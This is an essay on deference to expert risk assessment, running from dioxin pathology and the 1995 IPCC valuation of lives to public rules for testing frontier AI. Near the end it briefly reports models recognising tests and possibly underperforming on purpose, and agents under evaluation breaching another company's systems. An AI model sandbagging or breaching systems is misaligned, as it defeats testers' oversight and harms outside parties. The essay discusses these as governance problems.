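For example, pathologists have read one set of rat liver slides at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The slides came from female rats in a study that Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978, after giving rats dioxin for two years. Regulators relied heavily on the slides. Kociba's team read them first, Robert Squire reread them for the Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and a panel of seven pathologists did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The panellists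 could not agree and settled the classifications by majority vote. Their reading lowered the estimate of risk, and the state of Maine then relaxed its dioxin rules.

A pathologist has to classify each borderline growth as harmless or cancerous, and will understate the danger by calling them all harmless or overstate it by calling them all cancerous. Researchers normally hide from the pathologist which animals received the chemical, so that any bias affects all groups alike. That could not work here because the livers at the two higher doses showed visible signs of poisoning, and most of the borderline growths were in those livers.

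Choices about interpretation had even larger effects. Some toxicologists think dioxin is harmless below a threshold dose, and others think any dose carries some risk. Kociba's lowest dose caused no significant increase in tumours, which seems to support a threshold. But with only 50 rats in each group, the study could not have detected a 1% increase, which would be serious in a population of millions. Countries that assumed a threshold set dioxin limits about 100 times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States.

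Douglas argued that scientists have to be the ones who consider the consequences of error, because officials cannot weigh choices they never see. A minister who receives a tumour count does not know how many slides were borderline or which way the pathologists leaned. Douglas was replying to some philosophers who had argued that whoever uses the science should weigh those consequences.

Douglas gave values a limited role. The consequences of an error can affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but wanting dioxin to be harmless is never a reason to believe that it is. She thought scientists could ignore these consequences when the chance of error is tiny or an error would harm nobody.

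The slides are strong evidence that hidden choices can change a regulation, but weaker evidence that pathologists should consult their own values when they classify a growth. The panel could have published a low count, a high count and the number of slides in dispute, and let the regulators decide which error was worse.

### Hedged findings

Betz turns that suggestion into a general defence of value-free science. In his view, Rudner and Douglas assume that policy advice has to consist of plain statements, such as "dioxin causes cancer" or "the safe dose is X". He grants that their argument is very strong if so. But scientists can give a range, run several models side by side, or say what follows from a given assumption. For the nitrosamine, they could report that the dose lies between 0.03 and 2.7 parts per billion depending on the model. Unlike Jeffrey, Betz does not require a probability,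 so an adviser with no basis for weighting the models need not make up a probability. He cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, as a body that already works this way.

His motive is democratic. Like defenders of limited deference, he wants elected institutions rather than a handful of experts to set a society's goals.

In a later book, Douglas (2009) stressed that there is always a gap between evidence and theory. She answered this defence by arguing that experts can be wrong about how uncertain they are. If they decide that this further uncertainty is too small to mention, they have judged that nothing important depends on it, which Douglas considers a moral judgment. Betz responds that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt.

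That response works, but making a range safer also makes it less informative, and a ninetyfold range already gives a regulator little guidance. The standard of reasonable doubt also depends on values. Criminal courts demand more proof than civil courts because convicting an innocent person is worse than wrongly awarding damages. Still, a scientific body that adopts one high standard for everything it publishes makes that choice once and openly, which is better than making dozens of separate choices that nobody records.

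Assessors can also hedge only so much in practice. With only two options at each of the committee's 38 points, an assessor could produce about 275 billion different assessments, and somebody has to decide which few to show. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion on similar grounds, based on the form in which advisers have to communicate their results. If an adviser thinks a danger is probably moderate but may be severe, and has room for one word in a summary, the choice of word depends partly on which mistake would do more harm.

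Philosophers on the two sides have since moved closer together. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, reply to Brian MacGillivray's defence of value-free risk assessment. They concede that his criticisms defeat some versions of the argument from inductive risk, but maintain that research involves trade-offs no formal method can resolve. On the other side, Stamenkovic (2023) asks scientists only to minimise the influence of values when they accept or reject claims, not to exclude it. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, likewise describes value freedom as an ideal that scientists should follow as far as possible.

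Hedging removes much of the problem when evidence is plentiful, because a careful range can still be narrow enough to use. But when evidence is thin, the range becomes too wide to guide a decision, and someone has to narrow it on grounds other than the evidence.

### Which harms to count

Even with perfect data, a risk assessment would depend on decisions made before anyone collected the data about which harms matter, whose harms matter and how to add them up. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, and many others have used this argument from framing to challenge the idea of neutral risk assessment.

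*Judgment in the Risk Decision Process*, a chapter from a 1996 National Academies study, gives the example of American coal mining. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths per million tons of coal fell sharply, while deaths per thousand miners rose slightly. Both figures are correct, but a government that needs a certain amount of coal could reasonably cite the first to say that mining had become safer, and a union leader could just as reasonably cite the second to say that it had not.

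How deaths are counted and reported also affects how serious a risk appears. Counting lost years of life gives more weight to the young, while counting deaths treats a motorcyclist who chose to take a risk the same as the pedestrian he hits. After the Chernobyl accident, American analysts predicted about 50,000 additional cancer deaths. Soviet officials used the same model and announced an increase of about a quarter of one percent among the millions of people exposed.

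The choice of question can exclude what people care about most. Chester, a poor industrial city in Pennsylvania, already had two oil refineries and a waste incinerator when a company proposed a plant to clean contaminated soil. The state offered to assess the additional risk from that plant. Even an accurate assessment of that risk would not have told residents what they wanted to know, which was the combined effect of everything already there. The regional office of the Environmental Protection Agency eventually agreed to study the combined effect. The National Academies' *The Idea of Risk Characterization*, from the same 1996 study, says that getting the science right is not enough without also "getting the right science".

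Defenders of the division reasonably reply that experts can publish both deaths per ton and deaths per miner, and that a government can tell them which harms to investigate. But this works only if the government asks early enough. A harm can't be assessed later if nobody collected data on it, and a country without its own laboratories can't go back and collect the data.

### The price of a life in the 1995 climate report

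Governments noticed such a choice in the IPCC's second major report, and a dispute followed. A group of economists, including David Pearce of University College London and R. K. Pachauri of the Tata Energy Research Institute in India, had tried to work out how much the world should spend on slowing climate change. To compare the cost of cutting emissions with the damage from warming, they put a money value on deaths.

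Economists usually put a monetary value on saving a life by asking what people would pay for a little more safety. *The Use of Average Damages*, a section of the IPCC's next report, gives an example. If each of 100,000 people would pay $10 to reduce their risk of death by one in 100,000, they would together pay $1 million to save, on average, one life. Economists call that $1 million the value of a statistical life. People with less money can pay less, so the value is lower in poor countries.

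*Global row over value of human life* (Pearce, 1995) reports that the economists valued a life at between $1.5 million in the richest countries and $100,000 in the poorer developing ones. The Independent gave the figures as £940,000 in Europe and North America, £180,000 in the former Soviet Union and £62,500 in developing countries, where most of the deaths would occur. These values fed into an estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would cause damage worth only 1.5% to 2% of the world economy. Some estimates of the cost of cutting emissions were higher, so a government could have cited the comparison as a reason to do nothing.

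A made-up example shows how much the prices matter. Suppose climate scientists predict 100,000 deaths, 20,000 in rich countries and 80,000 in poor ones. Pricing each death at $1.5 million in rich countries and $100,000 in poor ones puts the loss at $38 billion. Pricing every death at $1.5 million raises it to $150 billion, with no change in the forecast of deaths.

The first open clash came in April 1995, at the first conference of the parties to the UN climate convention. Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a campaign group, had alerted developing countries to the figures, and the Indian delegation rejected the analysis as "absurd and discriminatory" (Global Dashboard, *How much is a life worth?*). In late July, at an IPCC meeting in Geneva, the governments of India, China, Cuba, Brazil and Peru said the work contained errors (India Environment Portal, *Choppy weather at climate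 meet*, 1995).

The immediate dispute was over the summary for policymakers, the short text that governments approve and most officials read. Delegations in Geneva rejected the draft summary of the economists' chapter as immoral and inaccurate because it implicitly endorsed the unequal values. They asked for one value for everybody, preferably the higher one. David Pearce said that the chapter itself was complete and could not be changed. According to a later account by Global Dashboard, the authors redid the analysis and the report came out six months late. The summary that governments finally approved recorded that there was no consensus on how to value lives or add them up across countries.

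In its later reports, the IPCC moved towards equal treatment. It described a method in which analysts apply the average damage to everyone, and IPCC (2007) noted that the panel had recommended a uniform approach for studies that put a money value on lives. Averaging treats people equally but does not necessarily raise the total. In the made-up example, the average value of a death is $380,000, so 100,000 deaths still come to $38 billion.

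The economists had a defence of local values, which was that a poor country deciding how much to spend on safer roads has good reason to use its own citizens' willingness to pay, since money spent on roads is not available for clinics. Climate change is different, because much of the pollution came from rich countries and many of the victims live in poor ones. Victims' ability to pay to avoid being killed is a strange measure of the harm others do to them. The choice between local and common values therefore depends on who is harming whom, and economists have no special authority on that question.

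The dispute supports the framing argument better than any of the chemical examples, because the problem was not uncertainty. Even if the economists had hedged every forecast as carefully as Betz recommends, they would still have counted a death in India as a fifteenth of a death in Germany. Appointing experts from more countries would not have been enough either, since one of the economists came from an Indian institute.

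The same dispute shows that experts can remove some value choices from an estimate. The experts could have reported the predicted deaths in each region without the prices, and India could then have accepted the forecast while rejecting the valuation. The prices were also easy to notice because anyone could compare two numbers. It would have been much harder for a delegation to notice a leaning in how pathologists read slides.

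### What a deferring state takes on

If the critics are right, a state that defers to experts on the facts also defers to them on some values, usually without knowing it. A health ministry might decide, after a long public debate, to tolerate no more than one cancer in a million, and then ask a foreign institute what dose of the nitrosamine meets that standard, treating the rat figures as a guide to people. An institute that prefers the multihit model will answer 2.7 parts per billion, and one that prefers the one-hit model will answer 0.03 parts per billion. The ministry's risk tolerance is the same either way, but the protection its citizens receive depends on the institute's choice of model. The country may also give up benefits it would gladly have accepted if the institute chooses the most cautious option at every step and the ministry then adds its own safety margin.

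Something similar can happen with frontier AI. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) says that capability thresholds "can encode risk tolerances in more implicit ways".

Some philosophers go further and deny that anyone can separate facts from values. Betz distinguishes this view, which he associates with Hilary Putnam and John Dupré, from the argument about inductive risk. This broader view rests on words that both describe and evaluate. Calling an act cruel, for instance, both describes it and condemns it. If all talk of risk were like that, asking experts for the facts alone would make no sense, and limited deference would be impossible even in principle.

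The argument from inductive risk depends on the distinction between evidence and values, so it does not show that the two are inseparable. Rudner's reasoning requires both the strength of the evidence and the seriousness of a mistake, and it would fail if nobody could tell them apart. Douglas also denies that values are evidence for a claim. Her survey of the field, *Values in Science*, treats inductive risk as a separate challenge from the difficulty of telling scientific values, such as accuracy, from moral and political ones.

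A state that has to rely on other people's experts needs to know which parts of an estimate depend on value choices. Toxicologists can count tumours at the tested doses without deciding how much cancer is acceptable, even if a few slides remain in dispute. They then choose a model to estimate the risk at low doses. The ministry can ask the institute which model it used, why, and what result the others would have given, but only if the institute has written down its choices and somebody at the ministry knows enough to ask.

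## The case for public rules on the value choices in an assessment

Advocates of public rules want governments to make all the value choices in a risk assessment before the work starts. A ministry could, for example, choose a dose model, publish its reasons, and have the institute use that model for every chemical. If the ministry waits until the assessment is over to ask which model the institute used, it has left that choice to the institute. Advocates accept the critics' point that an assessment cannot avoid value choices, but they want a body that answers to the public to make them.

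### Rules for judging cancer risk

American regulators had been trying to set such rules for about a decade before the 1983 Red Book, with mixed results. The National Academies' *Inference Guidelines for Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the Red Book, calls such a rule an "inference guideline" and defines it as an "explicit statement of a predetermined choice among the options" for inferring human risk from incomplete data. A guideline might specify which curve to use for low doses. Assessors then make that choice once for a whole series of chemicals rather than for each one.

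A general guideline makes it harder to skew the estimate. When officials pick a curve for a single chemical, they know which company makes it and what a ban would cost. They have much less idea who will gain when they pick one curve for all chemicals. Without a guideline, assessors may still settle into making the same choices each time, but outsiders have no way of knowing what those choices are.

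The EPA adopted the first formal guidelines in 1976. A few years earlier, its lawyers had summed up their expert witnesses' testimony on pesticides as a set of cancer principles, which implied that only a total ban was acceptable. Scientists, companies and Congress objected. The 1976 guidelines filled less than a page of the Federal Register, and most interested parties accepted them.

OSHA's 1980 rule ran to several hundred pages. It covered almost every part of hazard identification, was legally binding on companies and allowed few departures. The agency wanted to stop arguing the same questions for each chemical and to keep its approach steady when its political leaders changed. Opponents fought nearly every part of the rule, and by 1983 OSHA had not published any assessment based on it. The Consumer Product Safety Commission never used its own guidelines either. A court found that it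 had adopted them illegally, without letting the public comment.

A rule the FDA proposed about laboratory methods in effect set a risk tolerance. In 1962 Congress let the agency approve animal drugs that cause cancer, provided that no residue remained in the meat. Chemists' methods then became so sensitive that they could always find some residue. The FDA therefore proposed to accept any method that could detect residue posing a lifetime cancer risk above one in a million, and to ignore whatever such a method missed. Ten years later, the agency had still not formally adopted the rule but was using the calculations.

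These cases support rules that are brief, flexible and open to public comment. But the EPA's success is weaker evidence than it looks, because its text of less than a page leaves most of the committee's 38 points of judgment to the assessor. OSHA's rule probably met more resistance partly because it settled more of those points.

The 1983 committee wanted its uniform guidelines to allow exceptions when the evidence on a substance was unusual. It also wanted each agency to publish a written assessment before deciding whether to regulate. The assessment would distinguish the scientific grounds for its conclusions from the policy grounds, and independent scientists would review it. Without a written assessment, nobody outside the agency could tell whether its assessors had followed the guidelines.

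### Defaults and departures from them

In 1986 the EPA published fuller cancer guidelines, which told its assessors to use a version of the multistage model unless there was adequate evidence for another approach. In that version, cutting a low dose by a factor of 1,000 also cuts the risk by a factor of 1,000. Regulators call a choice like this a default. A company that believes its chemical is harmless below some dose has to persuade the agency, so the default favors the people exposed when nobody knows which model is right.

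The second National Research Council committee, which reported in 1994, approved of these defaults. But in the National Academies' *Strategies for Improving Risk Assessment*, it said the EPA also needed principles for choosing defaults and for deciding when to depart from them. Otherwise a company would not know what evidence it had to produce, and the agency could drop a default whenever that was convenient.

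The committee could not agree on what the principle should be. Some members favoured "plausible conservatism", which means using models that have scientific support and are unlikely to understate the risk by much. Others wanted the estimate most likely to be true. For the nitrosamine in cured meat, the first principle would point to the one-hit or multistage model. The second could point to the multihit model, and so to a much higher permitted dose, if biologists found that model the most credible.

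The committee's members concluded that the choice "ultimately depends on policy judgments". Many thought that people chosen by the public, directly or indirectly, should make it, and that a recommendation from scientists would make it look like a scientific question. Others replied that specialists understood the options best and should give their views, and that declining to recommend a principle was itself a policy choice. The committee printed papers by three members on the two sides and endorsed neither side.

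This episode is good evidence for public rules. Specialists found a value choice inside their own method, described it clearly enough for outsiders to argue about, and left it to public officials. But the members who wanted to recommend a principle were right that describing the choice required knowing the science. That suggests experts should draft the options and explain how each would change the estimates, and a public body should pick one.

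The 1994 National Academies committee also suggested how to handle rejected assumptions. If a company's case for a safe threshold was plausible but did not meet the EPA's standard, the assessor would base the estimate on the default assumption and tell the decision-maker about the alternative, the reasons for it and how much it would change the result. A deferring state would then get an estimate it could compare with others, and would know what the rule had excluded.

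### Who frames the question, and when

Defaults help an assessor answer a question, but someone still has to choose it. The National Academies' 1996 study *Understanding Risk* proposed that the people affected by a decision help frame the analysis from the start. It criticized the EPA's $6 million reassessment of dioxin, which drew on about $1 billion of research and still did not settle how dangerous dioxin was. Even a settled answer would have been of limited use, because officials needed it mainly for decisions about incinerators and contaminated sites, where dioxin was one of many chemicals and cancer one of many concerns.

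In East Liverpool, Ohio, a hazardous waste incinerator remained controversial through more than a decade of risk studies. Some neighbours objected to the timing of the definitive analysis, which had to wait for test burns at the plant. They feared that by then its owners would have spent so much that no government could refuse permission, whatever the tests showed. More precise emissions data would not have resolved this objection. Governments face the same difficulty with frontier AI if a developer runs its main safety tests after paying for a model's training. A rule on when to test could deal with it.

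Wider participation could also bring delay, expense and confusion. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* replies that excluding people also causes delay, because they go to court over a study's technical details when their real complaint is about what it omitted. The committee based this judgment on experience and offered no systematic comparison. For frequent decisions, it suggested consulting widely once, when writing the standard procedure, then allowing appeals in individual cases and reviewing the procedure periodically. That would suit AI, since companies release new models too often for a public inquiry into each.

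The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2008) changes the order of the work. Traditionally, an agency that notices a possible danger first asks how likely and how serious the harm is. Under the report's framework, the agency first asks what its options are, including doing nothing. Assessors then estimate how each option would change the risk. Officials check that the assessment is good enough to tell the options apart, and then choose.

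The authors kept the 1983 Red Book's distinction between risk assessment and risk management. They said that some readers had misinterpreted the book as advice to shield assessors from the decisions their work would inform. Assessors should know the options, but officials' preferences among them must not influence the calculations.

For a country without a frontier developer, starting from the options open to its government could change the whole assessment. Unlike the United States, Kenya cannot pass a law that makes an American company halt a training run. It can restrict how its banks use a model, strengthen its hospitals' computer networks, prepare for a disease outbreak or do nothing. A company's test of whether its model has reached a capability threshold would provide little evidence about which of these would help most.

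### Codex puts governments in charge of the assumptions

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the UN's food and health agencies run jointly, sets international food standards. In Codex's terms, member states meeting in its committees are the risk managers, and separate panels of scientists are the assessors. Its procedural manual treats the choices that the 1983 committee called risk assessment policy as part of risk management. Governments are therefore supposed to set this policy before an assessment begins, after consulting the assessors and other interested parties.

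The Codex committee on contaminants, for example, has a policy on which foods scientists should include when they estimate how much of a toxin people eat. A food qualifies if it contributes about 10% of the toxin's tolerable intake in one of the World Health Organization's regional diets, or about 5% in two or more of them. Foods that matter to a particular group of consumers can qualify below those levels. These technical-looking percentages help determine whose exposure counts. An assessor working from a worldwide average could easily leave out a grain that is a staple in only a few countries.

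Under Codex, states with different interests can agree on some assumptions in advance, but they may still not accept the result, as the members' narrow vote on the livestock drug ractopamine showed.

### What rules for frontier AI might cover

Developers now make most of the equivalent choices for AI. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body, found that companies had begun restricting models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but defined those thresholds themselves, without standardised tests or outside verification. The table uses invented rules to illustrate what public rules might cover. Marginal risk means the risk a model adds beyond what a chosen baseline, such as existing tools or rival models, already makes possible.

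| Value choice | What depends on it | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|---|
| Effort spent drawing out a model's abilities | Whether testers find what a patient criminal would find | Match the time, money and tools of a specified attacker, and report how results change with more effort |
| Baseline for marginal risk | How much of the danger counts as new | Compare the model with the tools available on a fixed date, as well as with its latest rivals |
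| Default when a test is inconclusive | Who bears the cost of the doubt | Treat the dangerous ability as present until tests rule it out |
| Safety margin | How early safeguards tighten | Publish the estimate without a margin and state any margin separately |
| Harms counted | Whose losses appear in the estimate | Include financial harm as well as deaths, and test in the languages of the states relying on the result |

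These choices can change the result of an assessment, as two examples with invented numbers show. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. A tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but one who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of seeing at least one success, if the attempts are independent. Or suppose a rule forbids any model that raises a novice's chance of completing the task by more than five percentage points, and each new model raises it by two. If testers compare each model only with the one before it, ten models in a row can pass while the novice's chance rises by 20 points.

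A model that succeeds at a task 14% of the time would still fail all 20 attempts in about 5% of tests. Twenty failures therefore don't prove that a model lacks the ability, though testers may be tempted to report that they do. As Rudner's argument implies, whether to call that result reassuring depends on how bad it would be to miss the ability.

The rule on languages would matter most to countries that do not build these systems. The panel reported that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. It also noted that an AI scam in East Africa might use mobile money and local languages, and that a test designed in California could easily miss it. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the panel recognised in its November brief that countries can use test questions developed with native speakers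 to see how a system performs locally. A state can contribute such questions without owning a frontier model.

States would not all want the same rules. With two options for each of the five choices, assessors could produce 32 assessments of one model. It would be more manageable to publish a main assessment that uses an agreed option for each choice, plus five others that each change one choice. A cautious state could then see how much its preferred baseline or default would change the result. This approach would miss some interactions between the choices, but six results are few enough for a small ministry to read.

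### The bodies that might set the rules

A national regulator, such as the one the Commons business committee reportedly wants for Britain, could adopt rules for one country. But a state that relies on foreign testers needs rules that those testers will also follow, so an international body is the natural candidate to write them.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes how governments help define the IPCC's questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, while experts assess the evidence and write the reports. Governments go through the summary line by line, and the experts check that each change still fits the underlying chapters. In 1995, this process let delegations reject the prices the economists had put on lives. IPCC authors also follow a published scale on which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%.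 Such a scale leaves an adviser less room to choose a word according to which mistake would be worse.

The International AI Safety Report gives governments much less control. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a representative to its advisory panel, but the independent experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content (Bengio, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

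The UN's panel is also largely independent of governments. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set it up with 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country or employer. Members must disclose conflicts of interest. Each year they produce a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary of existing research, and they can add shorter briefs.

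| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' role in framing | Help define the questions | Nominate advisers | Set the mandate and comment on the work |
| Who controls the final text | Experts write the report; governments approve the summary | Experts | Experts |
| Time between main reports | Six to seven years | About a year | One year |

The panel works much faster than the IPCC. Its members first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. They aimed for broad consensus and did not require every member to endorse every point. The next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

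Governments had argued about how independent the panel should be. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says in the Council on Foreign Relations article that the bloc wanted more say in nominating experts and a limited channel for governments to give the panel administrative and governance guidance. Richer states, he says, opposed any channel for government influence. His account comes from one side of the negotiation, but the resolution is consistent with it. Governments hear from the co-chairs up to twice a year and can express their views, but the panel does not have to act on them.

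Both sides had good reasons. Governments that can edit findings may remove the ones that embarrass them. But if governments have no say in the assumptions, the experts make the value choices themselves. Codex avoids this dilemma by letting governments set risk assessment policy before the work starts while leaving the estimates to scientists. The UN resolution contains no such step. As Oweke points out, it also doesn't explain how the panel should get its rules of procedure. In the IPCC, member governments decide these rules together.

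Governments did set one part of the panel's policy in advance when they limited its work to non-military matters. The panel followed this instruction and stated what it had left out, including the military side of chemical and biological misuse. Even readers who think the restriction unwise can see that it exists and who imposed it. Advocates of public rules want the same for the other choices.

The members of the UN's scientific panel chose their own definition of AI. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argued that this definition is political. The OECD defined AI systems in 2019 as pursuing "human-defined objectives" but dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 still described the systems as "designed" to operate with some autonomy. The panel wrote of machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning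 objectives or designers. In Salvaggio's view, this wording draws attention to what a system can do and away from the people who decided it should do those things.

The criticism of the definition is fair, but the definition's effect on the rest of the report is harder to find, because the panel discussed developers' decisions at length and, as Salvaggio acknowledges, named design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of one kind of harm. Still, a definition helps determine which causes an assessment investigates, and governments had no vote on this definition.

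The United States would oppose any attempt to give the panel rule-making powers. The Inquirer reported that when the UN chose the panel's members, Lovelace, speaking for the United States, said the country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. Lovelace also complained of the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. The objection about authority hardly fits the present panel, which has no authority over anyone, but it would apply more readily to a body that told American companies how to test their models. States could still agree on rules for the assessments they commission or rely on, but they would need the companies' cooperation to carry them out.

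### New judgments and the experts who write the rules

OSHA's unused rule suggests how hard it is to settle everything in advance, and AI changes faster than toxicology. Models can now sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and the panel warned that they might deliberately perform worse as a result. A rule about the number of attempts would not help a tester who suspects this. The tester would have to decide how much suspicion is enough to reject a reassuring result.

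The best reply combines the 1994 and 1996 proposals. Defaults can come with a general principle for cases they do not cover, such as preferring the error that does less harm. The tester applies the principle and records the choice, and a public body reviews it later. The first tester to meet a new problem still has to make a value judgment, but later testers can draw on that choice and its review.

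Quick revision leaves less time for scrutiny. In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" to reach world leaders in time. That is reasonable for a warning, but a rule that will govern many later assessments needs more scrutiny. A rule-making body might therefore issue a temporary default within weeks and let it lapse unless governments confirm it after consultation.

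A harder problem is that frontier experts may end up writing the rules. Few other people know how much effort it takes to draw out a model's abilities, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own models. According to Oweke, four of the panel's own 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, even though governments wanted to protect the panel from the technology industry. Even an honest expert may prefer the baseline or testing budget that their employer already uses.

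Having experts draft the rules and governments adopt them helps only if governments understand what they are adopting. Ministers can decide whether fraud counts as a harm, or whether to assume the worst when a test is inconclusive, without understanding machine learning. A rule on how much effort to put into testing is harder to understand, but experts can show what they found after a day, a week and a month of work. Governments could also require that some drafters have no financial ties to a developer.

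Many states may be left out when the rules are written. The panel cited a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. The 1996 committee thought this kind of exclusion serious enough to justify experiments with paying for affected groups to take part and find their own experts. The equivalent for an international body would be a fund for advisers who work for the states that lack them. Without such a fund, the United States, China and a few European governments may be the only ones to approve the rules.

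### What a state needs to question an assessment

Even good rules are of little use to a state that cannot tell whether testers followed them. According to the panel, governments' experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, and most countries depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. A company could promise to test against a well-funded attacker, stop after a day, and publish a report that looks much like one from a full test.

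But checking an assessment is easier than producing one, just as an auditor can check a company's accounts without being able to run the company. Suppose a reviewer picks 30 recorded results at random and repeats the tests. If a tenth of all the results are wrong, and repeating a test reliably exposes an error, the reviewer has a 96% chance of finding at least one. Repeating recorded tests will not reveal tests that the assessor ran but left out of the record. To catch those, the state needs the assessor to publish a list of planned tests before starting, so that it can ask about any missing from the record.

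The state also needs the written record that the 1983 committee asked for. Someone independent of the developer must have enough access to the model to repeat tests. That person need not work for the state, but the state should choose them or at least have a say in the choice. The assessor also needs to be under some obligation to answer questions, since a developer can ignore a request from a small country.

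Finally, the state needs a few people who can read the record and know what to ask. Such people are scarce even in rich countries, where the panel found that most governments lack the technical staff to keep up with AI. But they need not come from a frontier company. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reported that, in its November brief, the panel said countries can build local expertise by adapting openly available models to their own needs. Engineers who have done this will have seen how much a test result can change with the wording of a question or the number of attempts. Neighbouring countries could share a team of these engineers, and the panel suggested regional AI safety institutes as one way to build such capacity.

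A team like this could catch a missing test or an unexplained change of baseline, but it could not find an ability that nobody had tested for, and it would still have to trust whoever had access to the model. Public rules offer much less protection to a state without such a team, because it would have to take the assessor's word both about the risk and about whether the rules were followed.

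## The case for leaving both judgments to those who build the systems

If a state cannot check a developer's tests, the developer in practice already judges both how dangerous a model is and whether that danger is small enough to accept. Some people think developers should make both judgments, at least while the technology changes so fast. They argue that deciding sensibly how much risk to take with a system requires knowing how it works, what it is good for and what else its builders could have done.

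### A risk the builder can change

Developers are the first to see evidence of a model's risks. Their staff watch its abilities grow during training and often use it before anyone outside knows it exists. During that period, someone could steal the model, or it could act against instructions on the company's own network. Somebody has to judge at the time whether those risks are acceptable, and only the developer is in a position to do so.

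Developers can also change the risk they measure. Jones's model of extinction risk took the probability of disaster as given. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, objects to that way of thinking, which he compares to rolling "grim cosmic dice". He argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, which safeguards they add and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

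Suppose testers find that a model gives useful help with a dangerous virus. One filter would block 90% of the dangerous requests and wrongly refuse 1% of legitimate biology questions. A stricter filter would block 99% and wrongly refuse 15%. Retraining the model without certain papers might work better than either filter but would take two months. Whoever chooses is estimating risks and deciding how much to accept at the same time, and every choice requires new tests. If ministers had to approve each round, they would keep asking about options the engineers had already tried. The 1983 committee made the related point that assessors need to know which controls officials are considering.

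The third argument is that a company can act much faster than political institutions, which Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. In November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). No law had required the delay. Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend.

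These arguments show that developers must make many decisions about risk, because nobody else can make them in time. They are much weaker support for letting developers set the limit on acceptable risk. A legislature can set that limit in advance without ruling on every model, and engineers can choose a filter to meet a public limit as easily as one of their own. Developers also make money when the risk is judged acceptable. Their position differs from that of an airline pilot, who both judges the weather and decides whether to take off, because the pilot shares the danger and the passengers chose to board.

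Amodei responds to the problem of money by arguing that markets can also reward caution. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This is one executive's account of his own company's influence, and he accepts that commercial competition also pushes companies away from caution. If this works as he describes, it will spread the practices that recruits and customers notice, but it will do less for people in other countries who neither work for an AI company nor buy from one.

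### The Seoul promises

Current practice mostly leaves both judgments to developers. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and others joined later. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company sets the thresholds at which a severe risk, unless reduced, would be "deemed intolerable". The company should take input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", and explain how it decided. The UK government announced that the companies had also agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below the thresholds.

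Both judgments therefore stay with the company. Its home government may advise on the threshold, but the text gives no role to the government of a country that only uses the model. A country such as Kenya would have a say if a company chose to treat it as a trusted actor.

At the same summit, 27 nations made a more ambitious promise, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for when a model's abilities could pose severe risks. Shared thresholds would have given some countries without frontier developers a say in what risk is acceptable. Two years later, the UN's scientific panel found that companies still defined the thresholds themselves.

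### Who signs off

The European Union goes further than Seoul by putting legal duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models through its AI Act. A provider can show that it complies by signing the Act's Code of Practice and supplying a safety framework to the AI Office, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Under the Code, the provider assesses the risk, defines its own criteria for accepting it and justifies those criteria to the Office. The Office can object, and the Act lets the European Commission fine a provider or have a model withdrawn.

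The company still decides first whether a risk is acceptable, but a public body can reject that decision. This gives some influence to EU members without a frontier developer, such as Portugal, because they share in the institutions that supervise the Code. Countries outside the EU get no such influence, though they may benefit if a company uses the same safeguards everywhere.

California has made companies' promises enforceable without setting any limit of its own. A 2025 state law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. A company that promises little in its framework therefore has few ways to violate it, and Stelling and colleagues add that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

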